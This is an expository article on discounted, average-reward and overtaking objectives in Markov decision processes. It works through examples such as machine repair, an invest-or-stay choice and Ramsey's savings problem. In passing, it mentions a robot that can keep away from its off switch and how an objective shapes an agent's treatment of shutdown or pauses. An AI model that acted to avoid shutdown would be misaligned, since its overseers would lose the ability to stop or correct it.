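# Discounted, average-reward and overtaking objectives, and the incentives they give long-horizon agents

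## Decision processes, rewards and discounting

Discounted, average-reward and overtaking objectives are rules for ranking infinite sequences of rewards. They belong to the theory of sequential decisions, which economists, mathematicians and operations researchers developed largely in the 1950s and 1960s. The same theory is now the mathematical basis of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns to act from a numerical reward. An agent that acts only once can take the action with the highest expected reward, but one that acts forever has to compare infinite sequences. Defensible ways to do this include giving later rewards less weight (discounting), comparing long-run rates (average reward) and comparing running totals as they grow (overtaking). Discounting is the usual choice in reinforcement learning, so it comes first here.

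### States, policies and reward streams

The standard model is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a probability for each possible next state, and a reward at each step. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on anything earlier. Richard Bellman's classic 1957 study of these processes grew out of an equipment-replacement problem (Pitis, 2019, *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*), and a machine is still a good example. Suppose the machine is sound, worn or scrapped, and each day its owner either runs it or repairs it. Running earns money but may wear out a sound machine or wreck a worn one. Repair costs money and makes a worn machine sound again, but does nothing for a scrapped one.

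A policy is a rule for choosing actions. A stationary policy, such as "run when sound, repair when worn", uses only the current state, while other policies can also use the date and the history. Given a starting state and a policy, the process yields a stream of expected rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on, and we compare policies by comparing their streams.

The policy also determines which states matter in the long run. If the owner repairs the machine whenever it is worn, it moves between sound and worn for ever. Those states are then recurrent, meaning that the process keeps returning to them. If the owner never repairs it, the machine eventually breaks and is scrapped. Sound and worn are then transient, meaning that the process eventually leaves them for good, and scrapped is absorbing, meaning that the process never leaves it. The same state can therefore be recurrent under one policy and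 transient under another. Absorbing states are the usual model of an agent's permanent shutdown.

Adding up the rewards in an endless stream often fails to give a useful score, because the total is "typically infinite", as Jonsson (2020) puts it in *An Axiomatic Approach to Markov Decision Problems*. A stream that gives a reward of 1 per step and a stream that gives 2 per step both have infinite totals, so the totals cannot rank the second above the first. Some streams have no total. If the reward alternates between +1 and −1, for example, the running sum alternates between 1 and 0 forever. Addition works when the rewards stop, as in a board game that must end within a fixed number of moves, but a process that keeps producing gains or losses needs another scoring rule.

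### The discounted value

Discounting multiplies a reward t steps away by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is a number from 0 up to but not including 1. The discounted value of a stream is then

V = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + … = Σ γ^t r_t.

The discount weights have a finite sum, 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1−γ). If no reward exceeds R in absolute value, the value cannot exceed R/(1−γ), however long the process runs.

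The quantity 1/(1−γ) is also called the effective horizon, because the agent gives little weight to rewards more than roughly that many steps ahead. When γ is close to one, a small change in γ changes the effective horizon greatly.

| γ | Effective horizon, in steps | Weight on a reward 100 steps away | Steps until 1% of the total weight remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.00003 | 44 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.37 | 459 |
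| 0.999 | 1,000 | 0.90 | 4,603 |

Rewards beyond the horizon still count. At γ = 0.99, the first hundred steps carry about 63% of the total weight, and later steps carry the remaining 37%. The horizon is measured in steps, so at this γ an agent that acts ten times a second looks ahead about ten seconds, while one that acts once a second looks ahead about a hundred. Pitis compares this with interest, where the yearly rate on a loan is larger than the monthly rate on the same loan.

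Finite values make "optimal" a usable word. Write V(s) for the best discounted value obtainable from state s. It satisfies the Bellman equation:

V(s) = max over actions a of [ r(s,a) + γ × the expected value of V at the next state ].

Whatever the agent does now, at the next step it faces the same kind of problem from a new state, with all rewards multiplied by γ. We can solve the equation by starting with any guess for V, putting it into the right-hand side, using the result as the next guess, and repeating. If two guesses differ by at most D in every state, they differ by at most γD after one round. This makes the update a contraction, so every starting guess converges to the same unique solution. An agent that then picks a maximising action in each state follows a stationary policy. In a problem with finitely many states and actions, no other policy does better from any state, even if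 it uses the whole history.

The last column of the table also bounds the number of rounds needed to cut the error of a first guess to a hundredth, which is at most 44 at γ = 0.9 but may be as many as 4,603 at γ = 0.999. Planning for a more patient agent can therefore take more computation. Without a discount, the contraction disappears, and Dewanto and Gallagher (2021) point out in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* that the basic form of this procedure may then fail to converge.

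### What the discount factor stands for

The formula does not justify giving later rewards less weight. Dewanto and Gallagher distinguish problems where γ is part of the description of the world or the goal from problems where it is only part of the solution method. They call discounting artificial in the second case.

The discount factor γ can be read as a preference for earlier rewards. People often want things sooner, and a firm that can lend money at interest has good reason to prefer a payment today. Under this reading, (1−γ)/γ acts as an interest rate per step, about 1% when γ is 0.99. The discount is then part of the agent's goal, so agents with different values of γ have different goals.

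Discounting can also be interpreted without assuming impatience. Suppose that after each step the process ends with probability 1−γ, independently of everything else, and gives no reward afterwards. The agent collects the reward at step t only if the process has survived that long, which happens with probability γ^t. The expected undiscounted total therefore equals the discounted sum, and the effective horizon is the expected lifetime of the process. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) leaves γ out of its model because one can always simulate it by replacing a step's existing termination probability T with 1 − γ(1 − T). However, a constant γ represents a hazard that is the same in every state and that no action can change. A robot that can keep away from its off switch faces a hazard that depends on its actions, and Dewanto and Gallagher warn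 that a constant γ may misdescribe it.

Designers also use discounting for convenience. It keeps sums finite and makes the algorithms converge. It also reduces the noise in an agent's estimates from sampled experience, but introduces a bias towards the short term. Many designers set γ to 0.99 because they want good long-run performance and have found that this value trains well, not because they have a view about interest rates or the chance that the process ends. Dewanto and Gallagher call an artificial discount factor "sensitive" and "troublesome" because raising it slows learning, while lowering it may lead the agent to learn a policy that is poor by the designer's intended standard.

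Every reading of γ uses the same arithmetic, so observing the agent in one fixed environment will not reveal which reading applies. The readings differ in what would make γ wrong. If γ expresses a preference, it is hard to call it wrong. If it represents a hazard rate, it should match the actual rate. If it was chosen for convenience, it approximates some other objective and does harm exactly where it changes the policy.

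### Why the weights are geometric

Many sequences of weights decline, so the choice of 1, γ, γ², … needs an argument. The best argument is that geometric weights keep an agent's plans consistent over time. With other weights, an agent that makes a plan today may prefer a different one tomorrow, when each future reward is one step nearer, even though nothing unexpected has happened.

*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives a small example of hyperbolic discounting, which here weights a reward t steps away by 1/(1+t). Someone can buy a gym membership (reward −1), then exercise (−16), then enjoy the benefits (30). They can also go home, for a reward of 0, either before buying or before exercising. At the start, the full plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, which beats going home, so the person buys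 the membership. One step later, exercising is immediate and its reward counts in full. Continuing is now worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, which is less than 0, so the person goes home without using the membership.

Under geometric discounting, a person who plans to exercise still prefers to do so on reaching the gym. Exercising is worth −16 + 30γ at the gym and γ(−16 + 30γ) when viewed from the start. These values have the same sign because they differ only by the positive factor γ. A person with γ above 8/15 who owns a membership will therefore use it, while a person with γ below 8/15 foresees going home and never buys one.

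The general result goes back to the economist Robert Strotz, who explained it with dates in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1955). A plan made in 1956 will still be followed in 1957 if the importance of 1957 relative to 1958 is the same in 1957 as it was in 1956. When weights depend only on distance in time, this requires the ratio between the weights at distances 1 and 2 to equal the ratio between those at distances 0 and 1. The same argument applies to later years, so all ratios between neighbouring weights are equal and the weights form a geometric sequence.

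A few more kinds of discounting keep plans consistent if the weights can depend on more than the distance to a reward. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, allowed the discounting to change with the agent's age. They proved that plans stay consistent exactly when the weights used later are proportional to the original weights on the remaining dates. This condition holds for an agent that counts every reward equally up to a fixed calendar date, but not for one that always looks a fixed number of steps ahead. In one of their examples, the agent can collect 1/2 now, or wait and collect 2/3, then 3/4, and so on. With a window of two steps, waiting once always looks better than collecting now, so the agent keeps waiting and never collects. A geometric discounter with γ = 0.9 waits twice and takes the 3/4.

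People do seem to reverse their plans. The review *Does temporal discounting explain unhealthy behavior* describes an experiment in which participants chose healthy snacks more often when choosing a week ahead than when the snacks were in front of them, though it also cites later studies that dispute the hyperbolic explanation. Strotz wrote that someone who foresees such reversals can either bind their future self or choose only among plans they will actually carry out. Both remedies treat one person as several agents. Skalse and Abate draw the same conclusion for theory, since under hyperbolic discounting "the best policy" has no single meaning. In the gym example, whether the best policy is to exercise or go home depends on whether we use the person's evaluation when buying the membership or their later evaluation as a member.

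Consistency is a strong argument for keeping γ constant, but not for setting it below one. Weights of 1, 1, 1, … are also geometric, with γ = 1, and an agent that used them would have no reason to reverse its plans either.

### What the axioms support

Koopmans (1960), in *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience*, derived impatience from simple postulates about preferences over consumption in an infinite future, at least for broad classes of consumption programmes. Bleichrodt, Rohde and Wakker (2008), in *Koopmans’ constant discounting for intertemporal choice*, repaired technical gaps in the original analysis. Their version has two main conditions, both intuitive. The first, stationarity, is that if two programmes begin with the same consumption, dropping that first period and moving everything else one period earlier leaves the preference between them unchanged. The second is that trade-offs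 between today and tomorrow do not depend on what comes afterwards. Together with some regularity conditions, these imply that the agent maximises a discounted sum with a unique constant factor strictly between 0 and 1.

Jonsson shows that several criteria with no discounting, including overtaking, also satisfy stationarity, so stationarity alone does not imply impatience. Much of the impatience comes from the regularity conditions. One of these requires every programme to be exactly as good as some constant programme. Take a stream that pays 0 once and then 1 for ever, and compare running totals without a discount. A constant stream of 1 stays ahead of it by one unit for ever, while any smaller constant eventually falls behind. No constant stream is equally good, so an agent that compares undiscounted totals violates the condition, though this is not plainly irrational. Koopmans' approach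 gives good support to a constant γ and rather weaker support to γ < 1. It leaves the size of γ open, since 0.5 and 0.9999 satisfy the axioms equally well.

A constant discount factor is harder to justify once actions and chance are involved. Pitis started from seven axioms for an agent in a sequential decision process. Four are standard conditions for maximising expected utility. The other three require the agent to ignore actions it will never have occasion to take, keep its plans consistent, and treat the sufficiently distant future as negligible. Together, the axioms imply a Bellman-like equation in which the discount may vary with the state and action. The discount may exceed one for some states and actions, provided that the weight on future rewards shrinks in the long run. A fixed γ is therefore consistent with the axioms but not required by them.

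In Pitis' counterexample, a walker follows a high, middle or low path along a cliff. Staying on one path for ever is worth 50, 0 or 100 respectively. The walker can jump down a level but never climb back, and routes that change level have separate utilities. These preferences satisfy all the axioms, yet no three-state process with a fixed γ reproduces them. At γ = 0.9, rewards that fit the other routes imply that the low path is worth −30 and the middle one −20, which reverses their order.

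Pitis proved that for any γ below one, exactly one reward function keeps the agent's best policy optimal and gives every state its correct value under that policy. A designer who can rewrite the rewards can therefore get the same optimal behaviour from a short-sighted agent as from a patient one, so we can predict little about an agent's behaviour from its patience until the reward function is fixed. Inferior policies may still be ranked in the wrong order, which is a problem for an agent that never finds the best one.

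*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) treats the discount as part of the goal. Suppose an agent faces an even chance of two histories, one much better than the other, and must put one extra step in front of one of them. If it never cares which history the step delays, γ = 1 for that step. If it would rather delay the worse one, the strength of that preference determines a smaller γ. The agent's preferences therefore determine whether the objective is discounted, average or episodic. If a designer's real goal has γ = 1, the common practice of training with γ = 0.99 trains the agent for a different goal, which may or may not lead to the same behaviour.

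### The running example: STAY, INVEST and WASTE

In a small example, an agent in a starting state chooses once among three actions, each of which leads to an absorbing state with a constant reward.

- STAY pays 1 per step for ever.
- INVEST loses 10 on the first step, then pays 1.1 per step for ever.
- WASTE loses 10 on the first step, then pays 1 per step for ever.

The discounted values follow from the sum of the weights. STAY is worth 1/(1−γ). INVEST is worth −10 + 1.1γ/(1−γ), because its higher payments begin one step late. INVEST is the better choice when

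−10 + 1.1γ/(1−γ) > 1/(1−γ).

Multiplying both sides by 1−γ gives 11.1γ > 11, or γ > 110/111, about 0.991, which corresponds to an effective horizon of 111 steps. This matches the break-even time without discounting. Investing puts the agent 11 units behind on the first step, because it loses 10 instead of receiving the reward of 1 from STAY. The agent then recovers a tenth of a unit on each later step, so it needs 110 more steps to break even.

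| γ | STAY | INVEST | WASTE | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | −0.1 | −1 | STAY |
| 0.99 | 100 | 98.9 | 89 | STAY |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 1,088.9 | 989 | INVEST |

A discounting agent never chooses WASTE over STAY, however patient it is. The two give the same reward on every step after the first, so WASTE is worse by exactly 11 for every γ. That gap is more than the whole value of STAY at γ = 0.9 and about 1% of it at γ = 0.999.

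A discounting agent also gains nothing by keeping the option to invest open. If it collects 1 per step for k steps and then invests, the result is worth (1−γ^k) times the value of STAY plus γ^k times the value of INVEST. This weighted average can't exceed the larger of the two values, so the agent should either invest at once or never invest.

Pitis observes that raising γ from 0.990 to 0.991 increases the value of a constant perpetual income by more than 10%, and that this makes γ hard to interpret. In this example, the threshold lies between those two values, so the same change turns an agent that stays into one that accepts an immediate loss for a distant gain, even though the rewards and the world are the same. This raises the question of how much an agent's behaviour depends on the rule for adding up rewards when the reward function is fixed.

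## The average-reward criterion and what it ignores

The most direct way to rank endless streams without a discount is to compare their long-run rates. The gain of a policy π from a starting state s is its expected average reward over T steps, as T grows without limit:

g(π, s) = lim (T → ∞) of (1/T) × E[r₀ + r₁ + … + r_{T−1}].

If every reward lies between −R and R, so does every average, so the gain stays finite even when the total reward does not. A policy is average-optimal if no other policy has a higher gain from any starting state. In *Policy Gradient Algorithms in Average-Reward Multichain MDPs*, Lee and Ryu (2026) trace the criterion to Ronald Howard's 1960 work and its theoretical framework to David Blackwell's 1962 work.

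In the running example, STAY averages 1 over any number of steps. INVEST averages 1.1 − 11.1/T, which is below 1 until step 111 and then climbs towards 1.1. WASTE averages 1 − 11/T, which climbs towards 1. The gains are therefore 1, 1.1 and 1, so INVEST ranks first, and STAY and WASTE tie for second.

Some policies have no long-run average. If an agent collects 1 for one step, then 0 for two steps, 1 for four, 0 for eight, and so on, its average keeps swinging between about 2/3 and 1/3. To cover such cases, theorists usually define gain with the lower limit (lim inf), the lowest level to which the average keeps returning, which here is 1/3. This pessimistic convention makes little difference when states and actions are finite. Yu, Wan and Sutton (2025), in *Average-reward reinforcement learning in semi-Markov decision processes via relative value iteration*, note that in this case the ordinary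 limit exists for every stationary policy, and there is always an optimal policy that is stationary.

### Gain and bias in a two-state problem

This example uses the machine from the previous section, without the scrap heap for now. A sound machine earns 6 a day and is worn the next day with probability one half. The owner of a worn machine can either keep running it, which earns 2 a day and leaves it worn, or pay 3 for a repair that makes it sound the next day.

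If the owner repairs the machine whenever it is worn, it is sound on two days out of three, so the gain is (2/3) × 6 − (1/3) × 3 = 3. The gain is 2 if the owner never repairs it.

The gain of the repair policy is 3 whether the machine starts sound or worn, but a sound start is clearly better. Bias measures by how much. It is the sum of the differences between each day's expected reward and the gain:

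h(s) = E[(r₀ − g) + (r₁ − g) + (r₂ − g) + …], starting from s.

From a sound start, these differences are 3, −1.5, 0.75 and so on, which add up to 2. From a worn start, they are −6, 3, −1.5 and so on, which add up to −4. (If the differences cycle without shrinking to zero, the bias is the average of the running sums.) Over a long run of T days, the owner can expect a total of about 3T + 2 from a sound start and 3T − 4 from a worn one.

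Gain and bias together satisfy the average-reward optimality equation:

g + h(s) = max over actions a of [ r(s,a) + E h(s′) ],

where s′ is the next state. It plays the part that the Bellman equation plays under discounting. The right-hand side counts today's reward and the head start that tomorrow's state provides. Under the best action, these come to one day's worth of gain plus the head start of today's state.

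We can solve it by hand. Let d be h(sound) − h(worn), and guess that repair is the best action for a worn machine. The equation for the sound state then gives g = 6 − d/2, and the equation for the worn state gives g = −3 + d, so d = 6 and g = 3. The guess is correct because, in the worn state, running gives 2 + h(worn), while repair gives −3 + h(sound) = 3 + h(worn), which is 1 more.

An owner who runs the worn machine for one extra day and then goes back to repairing it stays behind by that margin, 1 unit, but has the same gain as before. *Asymptotically optimal regret in communicating Markov decision processes* (2025) calls such margins Bellman gaps.

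The equation determines only the difference between the two values of h, because it still holds when the same number is added to both. The actual biases are 2 and −4, the pair whose long-run average is zero: (2/3) × 2 − (1/3) × 4 = 0.

### When the starting state matters

One number g was enough in that example because the gain was the same from every starting state. Whether that is true in other problems depends on which states the agent can reach from each state.

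A problem is unichain if, under every stationary policy, the process settles into a single set of recurrent states, as it does in the two-state machine. The starting state then affects only the period before the process settles, which doesn't change the long-run average, so a stationary policy's gain is the same from every starting state.

A problem is communicating if, for any two states, some policy leads from the first to the second. The optimal gain in such a problem is the same from every starting state, though the gain of a particular policy may not be. For example, if two workshops are joined by a door and one is more profitable, a worker who never uses the door has a gain that depends on the starting workshop. The optimal gain is the same from both, because a worker who starts in the less profitable workshop can walk to the other. The optimal gain is also independent of the starting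 state in weakly communicating problems, which may include states that every policy eventually leaves for good.

In the remaining problems, even the optimal gain can depend on the starting state. Here, "multichain" refers to these problems, although Lee and Ryu apply the word to every finite problem. If the machine example again includes the scrap heap, and each day of running a worn machine wrecks it with probability 1%, the optimal gain is 3 from sound or worn and 0 from scrapped, because no policy leads back from scrapped. Yu and Heidt (2026), in *Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Multichain MDPs*, give the examples of a robot that descends a slope too steep to climb again and one that takes a risky route and damages its parts. They argue that essentially any real system with irrevocable decisions is a multichain problem.

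A multichain problem needs two equations, one nested in the other. The first is

g(s) = max over actions a of E g(s′),

and the second is the earlier equation, with g(s) in place of g and the choice restricted to actions that achieve the maximum in the first. No rewards appear in the first equation. An action passes it only if it preserves the best long-run rate still available, whatever the action pays today.

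For a worn machine, repair preserves an expected gain of 3, while one day of running lowers it to 0.99 × 3 = 2.97. The first equation therefore excludes running, even if each day of running yielded a reward of a million. A discounting owner would run the machine for that reward unless the effective horizon exceeded roughly 33 million days.

*Vector Bellman Theory for Multichain Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* (2026) sets out the general rule behind the figure of 2.97. In a multichain problem, the gain from each starting state is the average of the rates in the recurrent sets, weighted by the chance of ending up in each set. An average-reward agent therefore judges an irreversible choice by the expected value of the permanent rate it leads to.

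A small chance of an irreversible mistake can have a large effect if the agent faces it repeatedly. An owner who runs a worn machine on only one worn day in a billion will still wreck it eventually, so the gain falls from 3 to 0. Lee and Ryu point out that gain can jump when a policy changes by an arbitrarily small amount. The policy's discounted value changes smoothly.

### Indifference to finite losses

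Yu and Heidt's method for multichain problems shows how little of the reward function the criterion uses. They divide the states into regions where the agent could remain forever and states it only passes through, then find the best rate within each region. The remaining problem is to choose where to stop. They give the agent the rate of the region in which it settles and set every other reward to zero.

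INVEST, for example, has a gain of 1.1 however large its first-step loss. If that loss were a million instead of 10, INVEST would need about ten million steps to catch up with STAY, and an average-reward agent would still strictly prefer it. The agent would also accept a loss of a million to raise its reward rate permanently from 1 to 1.000001, though it would need about a trillion steps to recover the loss. It would even accept that loss for a one-in-a-million chance of moving from 1 to 1.1, because that chance raises its expected gain by a ten-millionth. A discounting agent always has a limit on the loss it will accept. At γ = 0.999, the limit is 98.9 for the original improvement to 1.1.

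An average-reward agent is indifferent between WASTE and STAY, so its choice depends on something other than the criterion, such as the order in which a program lists the actions. The agent is also indifferent to any other harm that reduces its reward only finitely often. Suppose a factory agent loses 1,000 units of reward for each chemical spill. A spill every thousand steps lowers its gain by 1, which may well be enough to change its policy, but a hundred spills in the first year and none afterwards leave its gain unchanged.

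Finite delay and idleness also leave the gain unchanged. If the agent can wait in the starting state for a reward of 0, it can wait a million steps before it invests and still have a gain of 1.1, though waiting forever would reduce the gain to 0. The first nested equation permits waiting at every step, since the option to invest remains open. The second equation rules out a policy of always waiting. Indifference to finite delay also affects how an agent treats a pause, as opposed to a permanent shutdown.

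Such losses can occur in ordinary planning too. In one of Yu and Heidt's examples, an agent moves around a loop of three states that yields 2/3 per step, and the best plan is to leave the loop for an absorbing state that yields 1. The agent can go directly to the exit and receive a reward of −K, or go the long way round and receive 2. Both routes have a gain of 1, and a planner that looks for the quickest way to the exit takes the direct one. The avoidable loss, K + 2, can be arbitrarily large.

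### The standard objection and the reply from bias

Jonsson calls average reward the most studied criterion for undiscounted problems and also the one most easily criticized. The standard criticism is that improvements in any finite number of periods don't change the long-run average. The criterion therefore violates a basic monotonicity condition, which requires a stream to rank higher than another if it is never worse and is better at some step. STAY is never worse than WASTE and is better by 11 on the first step, yet the two tie. The problem is especially serious if each step stands for a generation and its reward for that generation's welfare. Ruining the next thousand generations would then make no difference to the ranking, provided that later ones did as well as they would have otherwise. Jonsson notes that concerns about fairness between generations have traditionally ruled out both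 average reward and discounting.

*Economic Model Predictive Control as a Solution to Markov Decision Processes* (2024) describes average-optimal policies as poorly suited to engineering practice, because averaging makes a system's transient behaviour irrelevant and leaves several policies tied for best.

The usual response is to keep the average-reward criterion and break ties by bias. Among the average-optimal policies, a bias-optimal policy has the highest bias from every starting state. In the running example, each absorbing state has a bias of 0, so the bias of an action at the start is its first reward minus its gain.

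| Action | Gain | Bias at the start |
|---|---|---|
| STAY | 1 | 0 |
| INVEST | 1.1 | −11.1 |
| WASTE | 1 | −11 |

If INVEST is not available, bias ranks STAY above WASTE by 11 units, exactly the amount the agent would throw away. If INVEST is available, each step of waiting lowers the bias by 1.1, so the agent should invest at once. Bias also selects the long way round the loop in Yu and Heidt's example. Bias therefore addresses the objection about ties quite well.

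Bias optimality does not reduce the willingness to accept losses. Bias only compares policies with equal gain, so INVEST is still bias-optimal, and would be even if its bias were minus a million. The owner of the worn machine still turns down the million a day to avoid a 1% risk of scrapping it. Someone who objects to average reward because it puts a small permanent improvement ahead of any finite loss will object to bias optimality for the same reason.

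Finding a bias-optimal policy takes more than solving the optimality equation. If INVEST is removed, the optimal gain is 1 in every state. In an absorbing state with reward 1, the equation reduces to 1 + h = 1 + h, so any h satisfies it. For example, h can be 0 in STAY's absorbing state and 20 in WASTE's. At the start, STAY then scores 1 + 0 = 1 and WASTE scores −10 + 20 = 10. These values solve the equation but lead to choosing WASTE. That policy is average-optimal, as the theory guarantees, but it earns 11 units less than STAY and never makes up the difference. A further nested equation is needed to force h to equal the true bias, which is 0 in both absorbing states.

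Machine learning researchers took a long time to progress from average-optimal to bias-optimal policies. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning* (Mahadevan, 1996) surveyed existing algorithms and found that several could provably reach average-optimal policies, but none could reliably find the bias-optimal ones. *A nearly Blackwell-optimal policy gradient method* (Dewanto and Gallagher, 2021) proposed optimising gain first and then bias. One of Yu and Heidt's algorithms has convergence guarantees for nearly bias-optimal policies in general multichain problems, provided that the learner knows which transitions are possible.

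Some policies tie even on bias. Dewanto and Gallagher describe two routes to a final state with no further reward. Both collect a total of 2, so their bias is the same, although a finer criterion ranks one above the other. In finite problems, bias optimality is equivalent to average overtaking, a criterion that compares running totals directly.

### Where the long-run rate is a natural measure

Average reward works best when a process runs for a long time, keeps returning to the same states and is soon unaffected by where it started. The expected total over T steps is roughly gT plus the bias, so the gain g is a good summary when the bias is small compared with T. For the two-state machine, the average over the first 30 days from a sound start is about 3.07, close to the gain of 3. For INVEST, the average over the first 30 steps is 0.73, far below its gain of 1.1, so the gain is a poor guide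 for anyone who expects to stop at step 30.

Many problems in operations research are of the first kind. A manager of a busy checkout cares about the average cost of waiting per hour, and the queue on the first morning hardly affects it. Lecture notes from Leiden University apply the theory of total, discounted and average reward to inventory, production and queueing systems. Howard (1964), in *Research in Semi-Markovian Decision Structures*, listed maintenance, replacement and inventory control among the uses of a model in which decisions can take different lengths of time. The natural objective in such models is reward per unit of time, since a three-day repair should count as three days. Mahadevan also recommended average reward for cyclical tasks, and Shtossel, Shaham and colleagues (2026), in *A Harmonic Mean Formulation of Average Reward Reinforcement Learning in SMDPs*, report renewed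 interest in it for tasks that never end.

The case for the average-reward criterion is strongest when every state is recurrent under every stationary policy. Dewanto and Gallagher point out that no stationary policy then has transient states whose rewards the average could miss, so there are no ties between stationary policies for bias to break. The designer also has no discount factor to tune, and the best policy does not depend on where the agent starts. Even then, an agent whose policy can depend on the date could idle for a year without lowering its gain.

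The average-reward criterion is a poor fit for tasks that end. If a game finishes in an absorbing state with no reward, every policy has a gain of 0, so the criterion ranks a win and a loss equally. Dewanto and Gallagher add a reset step that starts a new game, so that the agent plays for ever. This restores a useful ranking, but the objective becomes reward per step rather than reward per game. Suppose a win is worth 1 and a loss 0. An agent that wins every game in 49 moves earns 1/50 = 0.02 per step, counting the reset. An agent that plays 24-move games and wins 90% of them earns 0.9/25 = 0.036, so the criterion favours the agent that loses more often.

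## Overtaking criteria: comparing running totals

Average reward depends only on the long-run rate, so finite losses count only if bias is added as a tie-breaker. Overtaking criteria instead compare running totals. Roughly, one reward stream ranks above another if its total is higher from some point on. Economists developed the idea to study saving.

### Ramsey's savings problem

Ramsey's *A Mathematical Theory of Saving* (1928) asked how much of its income a nation should save. Saving resembles INVEST in the running example, since it reduces enjoyment now and increases it later, partly for people not yet born. Ramsey called discounting later enjoyments "ethically indefensible" and refused to do it. Later economists agreed, and Cai and Nitta's *Treating the Future Equally* quotes Roy Harrod, who called discounting "a polite expression for rapacity".

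Ramsey avoided infinite totals by assuming a highest obtainable rate of enjoyment, which he called Bliss, and minimising the total shortfall from it. That shortfall can be finite even when total enjoyment is not. To minimise it, the rate of saving multiplied by the marginal utility of consumption should equal the current shortfall from Bliss. In Ramsey's illustration, a family with an income of £500 should save about £300. Living on the remaining £200 gives a utility of 3, which is 5 below the Bliss level of 8. An extra pound of spending adds about 1/60 to utility, so saving £300 satisfies the rule, since 300 × 1/60 = 5. Ramsey conceded that this was far more saving than anyone would normally suggest.

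In the running example, the highest rate is 1.1 per step. INVEST falls short of it by 11.1 in total, the negative of its bias. STAY falls short by 0.1 on every step, so its total shortfall is infinite. WASTE's total shortfall is also infinite. Ramsey's method therefore ranks INVEST first but cannot rank the other two against each other.

We can separate the streams by subtracting them from each other instead of from Bliss. *Limit of the Solutions for the Finite Horizon Problems* (Cai and Nitta, 2008) traces this more general approach to von Weizsäcker (1965) and Atsumi (1965), and to refinements by Gale (1967) and Brock (1970).

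### The definition

Let D(T) be the lead of stream u over stream v after T steps:

D(T) = (u₁ − v₁) + (u₂ − v₂) + … + (u_T − v_T).

Under the overtaking criterion, u is at least as good as v if the lim inf of D(T), the lowest level to which the lead keeps returning, is zero or more. If u is at least as good as v but v is not at least as good as u, then u is strictly better. A policy is overtaking optimal if, from every starting state, its stream of expected rewards is at least as good as that of every other policy.

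In the running example, INVEST's running total catches up with STAY's at step 111 and exceeds it by a growing margin from step 112. STAY's total exceeds WASTE's by 11 from the first step on. The overtaking order is therefore INVEST, STAY, WASTE, with no ties.

An overtaking agent accepts large finite losses for a permanently higher reward rate as readily as an average-reward agent does, because the higher rate eventually makes up for any such loss.

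The criterion can also make sense for a process that will end. Ashkenazi-Golan, Flesch and colleagues (2019), in *Reachability and safety objectives in Markov decision processes*, have in mind a decision-maker who knows that the process will last a long time but not exactly how long. A policy that stays ahead from some date onward is attractive in that situation. However, the definition doesn't limit how late that date can be, and the process may end before it. Someone who expects about 50 steps has no reason to choose INVEST. Ord (2025), in *Evaluating the Infinite*, points out that an infinite expected duration arises more easily than it may seem. If a process faces a constant hazard of ending, and every hazard rate between zero and some maximum is equally likely, the process is sure to end but its expected duration is infinite.

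### When the lead keeps changing hands

Overtaking can fail to rank two very simple streams. Jonsson (2022), in *An axiomatic approach to Markov decision processes*, adapts an example from Denardo and Miller. An agent chooses once, between actions that we can call NOW and LATER. NOW pays 2 and leads to state A, while LATER pays c and leads to state B. After that, the process alternates between A and B whatever the agent does, and pays 0 on leaving A and 2 on leaving B. The streams are

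NOW: 2, 0, 2, 0, 2, …
LATER: c, 2, 0, 2, 0, …

LATER is the same stream as NOW, postponed by one step, with a payment of c for the delay. These are the running totals when c = 0.5:

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NOW | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| LATER | 0.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 6.5 |
| Lead of NOW | 1.5 | −0.5 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 1.5 | −0.5 |

In general, NOW's lead is 2 − c after an odd number of steps and −c after an even number. If c is between 0 and 2, the lead changes sign at every step, so neither action is at least as good as the other. Since this is the only choice in the problem, no policy is overtaking optimal.

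The trouble comes from the regular alternation. Suppose that each move between A and B fails with probability 1%, and the process then pays the usual reward but stays where it is. The expected rewards in both streams gradually stop alternating, and NOW's expected lead settles at about 0.99 − c, so overtaking ranks the actions for nearly every c. But randomness does not always help. Jonsson cites Nowak and Vega-Amaya's example of a problem with random transitions that has no overtaking-optimal policy, even among the stationary ones.

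Ashkenazi-Golan and colleagues studied agents that try to reach a target state. In one example, one strategy always takes an action that succeeds with probability 1/2, and another repeats a cycle of three actions with success probabilities 0, 7/8 and 0. After each full cycle, the two are equally likely to have reached the target. Within each cycle, the steady strategy is ahead after one step and behind after two. Their definition requires one strategy to be strictly ahead at every step from some point on, so it doesn't rank these two. Under the lim inf definition they tie, because the lead shrinks towards zero. They also proved that if the transition probabilities in such a problem are drawn at random, some stationary strategy overtakes every other stationary one. Such failures therefore seem to require rather special probabilities, though designed systems with fixed cycles may well have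 them.

### Settling for a policy that nothing overtakes

A weaker definition, which Brock called weak maximality, requires only that no other policy be strictly better. Both NOW and LATER satisfy it whenever c is between 0 and 2. At c = 1.99, NOW counts as optimal even though it is ahead by 0.01 half the time and behind by 1.99 the other half.

Economists have often used the weak version in growth models. Cai and Nitta (2008) give an example in which an economy turns capital k into output k^α. They show that no attainable plan overtakes one that always saves the share αβ of output, where β is the discount factor. With α = 0.3, the economy saves 27% of output at β = 0.9 and 30% without discounting (β = 1). Giving up discounting therefore does not always require savings as extreme as Ramsey's.

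Even this weak kind of optimum does not always exist. Ashkenazi-Golan and colleagues constructed a target-reaching problem in which every strategy is overtaken by another, although this example is also delicate.

### Averaging the running totals

In 1966 Arthur Veinott proposed averaging the lead over time before taking the limit. Under average overtaking, u is at least as good as v if

lim inf (T → ∞) of (1/T) × [D(1) + D(2) + … + D(T)] ≥ 0.

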